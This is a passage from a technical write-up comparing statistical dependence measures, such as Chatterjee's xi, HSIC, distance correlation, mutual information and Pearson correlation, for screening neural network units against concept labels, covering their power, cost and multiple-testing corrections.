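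Bins that are too wide hide oscillation. Ten bins over the numbers 0 to 99 each contain one full cycle of the cosine, so η is exactly 0. No other measure could detect the oscillation from those bins, because the activations have the same distribution in each. With fifty bins of two numbers each, η rises to 0.95. But fifty bins also raise the η that typically arises by chance, to about 0.22 with 1,000 inputs.

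Analysis of variance compares only means, so it misses the unit at +1 or −1. Binning the activations and comparing the share of inputs in each bin that contain the concept detects that unit perfectly.

### Comparing whole distributions

The Kolmogorov filter scores a unit by the largest gap between its cumulative curves with and without the concept:

K = max |F₁(t) − F₀(t)|

The mean-variance index handles any number of categories. It compares each category's curve Fₖ with the curve F for all inputs, where pₖ is the category's share of the inputs:

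MV = Σ pₖ ∫(Fₖ(t) − F(t))² dF(t)

With two categories, this is pq∫(F₁ − F₀)² dF. It differs from the energy distance mainly in weighting each threshold by how many activations lie near it. Both screens only require sorting each unit's activations, and a few very large activations can't dominate them. The unit at +1 or −1 has a K of 0.5. A numeric label must be binned first, which again risks hiding oscillation.

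These screens can miss a signal carried by a few strong activations. If a random 10% of a unit's activations rise by three standard deviations when the concept is present, the largest gap is only 0.087. A gap that size reaches the 5% threshold of the usual test with about 1,000 inputs, while Pearson correlation needs about 240.

Mutual information, which Knauer and Rodner used on TabPFN, also compares distributions:

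I = Σ p(x, y) · log[p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))]

Mutual information is hard to estimate from a sample. If we sort activations and labels into ten bins each, an unrelated unit gets an average score of about 81/(2n) on n inputs, or 0.04 on 1,000 inputs. This is the true mutual information between two normal variables with an r of 0.28. A mostly inactive latent fills fewer bins and gets a smaller chance score, so the bias also distorts the ranking.

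An estimator based on nearest neighbours avoids bins. Reshef and colleagues timed it at 0.093 seconds for 10,000 inputs, so screening Llama would take about 12 hours. They also found that how evenly it scored different relations depended heavily on the sample size and on which variable was noisy.

### Chatterjee's rank coefficient

Chatterjee (2019), in *A new coefficient of correlation*, sorts the inputs by one variable and measures how much the other jumps between neighbours. If we sort by label and let rᵢ be the rank of the i-th activation in that order, the coefficient without ties is

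ξ = 1 − 3Σ|rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ| / (n² − 1)

When the activation follows the label, neighbouring inputs have similar activations and the jumps are small. In large samples, ξ tends to 1 if the activation is a function of the label, whatever its shape, and to 0 only if the two are independent. ξ therefore ranks a perfect U-shaped unit level with a perfect linear one, but distance correlation does not. For independent continuous variables, ξ is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance 0.4/n, so p-values can be computed without shuffling.

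With one input for each number from 0 to 99, the ten-period cosine has a ξ of 0.44. Under the normal approximation, the Bonferroni cut-off for all of Llama's neurons is about 0.33, so 100 inputs are enough to detect it, compared with about 8,800 for distance correlation. The range-tuned unit also passes, with a ξ of 0.89 on 100 evenly spaced inputs.

The coefficient can miss a wave that changes too quickly for the spacing of the labels. For example, a unit whose activation alternates between even and odd numbers scores −0.98 with one input per number, but 0.80 with ten inputs per number.

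The score also depends on which variable we sort by. In large samples, the range-tuned unit scores 1 when we sort by label but only 0.045 when we sort by activation. The unit at +1 or −1 scores 0.33 when we sort by label and 1 when we sort by activation. Chatterjee suggests taking the larger of the two scores, although this maximum needs a permutation test.

### A kernel with an adjustable width

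The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) follows the recipe for distance covariance, but it replaces the distance between two values with a similarity, often the Gaussian kernel

k(y, y′) = exp(−(y − y′)² / 2σ²)

The bandwidth σ sets how close two values must be to count as similar. We can normalise the result as for distance correlation.

With this kernel on the numbers and simple products on the activations, the normalised score for the ten-period cosine is 0.16 at σ = 1, 0.12 at σ = 2 and below 0.01 at σ = 5. The unit's squared distance correlation is 0.003. Shen and colleagues show that their chi-square test also applies to HSIC, and with σ = 2 the screen of Llama would need about 220 inputs. A common default sets σ to the median distance between labels, here about 29, which would make the cosine almost undetectable.

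A narrow kernel is less sensitive to slow trends. For example, with σ = 1, a unit exactly proportional to the number scores only 0.19. The direct method also compares every pair of inputs, so at the speeds Reshef and colleagues measured, screening Llama would take about 137 days with 10,000 inputs but 11 hours with 500.

### Which measures win on which shapes

Reshef and colleagues compared the power of these measures, meaning how often each detects a real relation. They tested eight relations with 500 inputs, simulated 1,000 data sets at each of 100 noise levels, and tuned every measure that had a setting. They ranked the measures by how strong a relation had to be for a 50% chance of detection. Distance correlation came tenth of twelve, HSIC eleventh and Pearson correlation last. But when they left out a fast sine wave and a circle, distance correlation rose to third.

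Reshef and colleagues had developed the two top-ranked measures themselves. Both are computed by laying many grids over the scatterplot and calculating mutual information on each. The maximal information coefficient (MIC) is the largest normalised value, and the total information coefficient is the sum of the values. Chatterjee objects that MIC can be close to 1 for a noisy relation. For two round clusters of points, where knowing one variable reveals only which cluster the other is in, MIC was 1.00 and ξ was 0.48.

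Reshef and colleagues also cite a study of real gene data in which a grid-based test found 3,312 relations. On ranks, Pearson correlation found 74% of them and distance correlation found 86%. A simple screen for steady trends therefore caught most of these relations, though genes may not be a good guide to neurons.

Chatterjee's own simulations used 100 inputs and six relations. ξ had more power than distance correlation, HSIC and two other tests on a W shape and an eight-period cosine, but less on linear and circular relations and on one where the spread changes. Chatterjee also applied the tests to the activity of 4,381 yeast genes over 23 time points. At a 5% false discovery rate, ξ selected 215 genes that no other test did, and the ones Chatterjee plotted oscillated clearly.

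*On the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation* (Shi, Drton and Han, 2020) tested ξ on weaker relations. It compared ξ with Hoeffding's D, which averages the squared gap between the joint cumulative distribution and the product of the separate ones, and with an older kernel-based estimate of the quantity that ξ estimates. The strength of each relation shrank in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grew, so detecting it stayed about equally hard for an efficient test. The table gives the share of 1,000 simulations in which each test detected the relation at the 5% level.

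| Relation | Inputs | ξ | Kernel version | Hoeffding's D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 500 | 0.103 | 0.178 | 0.954 |
| Linear | 10,000 | 0.045 | 0.058 | 0.951 |
| W shape | 500 | 0.719 | 1.000 | 0.654 |
| W shape | 10,000 | 0.105 | 0.997 | 0.754 |
| Two-period cosine | 500 | 0.688 | 1.000 | 0.635 |
| Two-period cosine | 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.994 | 0.726 |

ξ is therefore best for strong oscillation in small samples. For a weak linear relation between normal variables, it averages about 0.55r², according to a formula from Azadkia and Dette (2026), in *Kernel Estimation Of Chatterjee's Dependence Coefficient*. At an r of 0.1, a Bonferroni-corrected screen of Llama with ξ would need about 350,000 inputs, compared with 3,400 for distance correlation and 2,800 for Pearson correlation.

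Newer versions of ξ reduce this weakness. *On boosting the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation* (2021) compares each input with several neighbours instead of one. To detect a linear relation half as strong, the original ξ needs 16 times as many inputs and Pearson correlation needs four times. Azadkia and Dette show that the kernel version can bring the factor for ξ close to 6.3, and that with suitable kernels its running time grows only like n log n.

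Speed is no longer a strong reason to choose ξ. Chatterjee timed it at 0.011 seconds for 10,000 inputs, compared with 89 seconds for distance correlation, but the distance correlation run used 200 shuffles and an algorithm that compares every pair of inputs. The sorting algorithm and the chi-square test have removed most of that difference.

### When r and dCor rank units differently

Pearson correlation (r) and distance correlation (dCor) can both detect two units but rank them in opposite orders. Josse and Holmes (2014), in *Tests of independence and Beyond*, give a formula that helps explain this. If we square every distance before computing squared dCor, the result is r². According to *Notes on the interpretation of dependence measures* (2020), the coefficient approaches |r| as the exponent on the distances increases from 1 toward 2. Squaring gives the largest distances far more weight,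 so a few extreme inputs affect r much more than dCor.

Suppose unit A's activation and its label are independent and normally distributed, except that on one input in a thousand both rise by 100 standard deviations. Unit B's activation equals its label, except that on one input in a thousand the label is 22 and the activation is −22.

| Unit | r | dCor |
|---|---|---|
| A: unrelated except on rare inputs | 0.91 | 0.30 |
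| B: identical except on rare inputs | 0.35 | 0.995 |

With 10,000 inputs, both coefficients would detect both units, but Pearson correlation would rank A first and distance correlation would rank B first. Rarer and more extreme inputs can widen the gap almost without limit. It makes sense to rescore the top units without their few most extreme inputs, especially when the two rankings disagree.

### Running several screens

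Chatterjee's coefficient can find all three example units, but it detects weak linear relations poorly, so a researcher may want to run several screens. Running three screens on Llama involves about 1.4 million tests, and keeping the highest scorers from each without a further correction could triple the expected number of false positives.

The simplest correction is to multiply each unit's smallest p-value by the number of screens. This is valid however the screens are related, and the result can go into a Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg correction across units. With three screens, the nC required for distance correlation under Bonferroni rises from 27.2 to 29.3, which means about 8% more inputs.

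Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the p-values, is unsafe here because it assumes the tests are independent. If two nearly identical screens both give a p-value of 0.0001, Fisher's method returns about 0.0000002, although the second screen added almost no evidence.

The Westfall–Young method can account for the overlap between screens by using the same shuffles for all of them. After each shuffle, the researcher records the smallest p-value across all units and screens. If two screens usually agree, using both then requires a significance threshold only slightly stricter than using one.

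Another option is to combine two complementary scores in one test. *On relationships between Chatterjee's and Spearman's correlation coefficients* (2023) uses the larger of ξ and Spearman correlation, so that the test also detects monotonic trends, which ξ detects poorly. For neurons, Pearson correlation may complement ξ better, since Spearman correlation scored low in the comparison by Oikarinen and colleagues.

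Reshef and colleagues suggest using one measure to decide which relations are significant and another to rank those that pass. The ranking adds no tests, so it needs no further correction for multiple testing. A researcher could select units with the chi-square test of distance correlation and then order them by ξ, which would keep noisy linear units from ranking above clean nonlinear ones.
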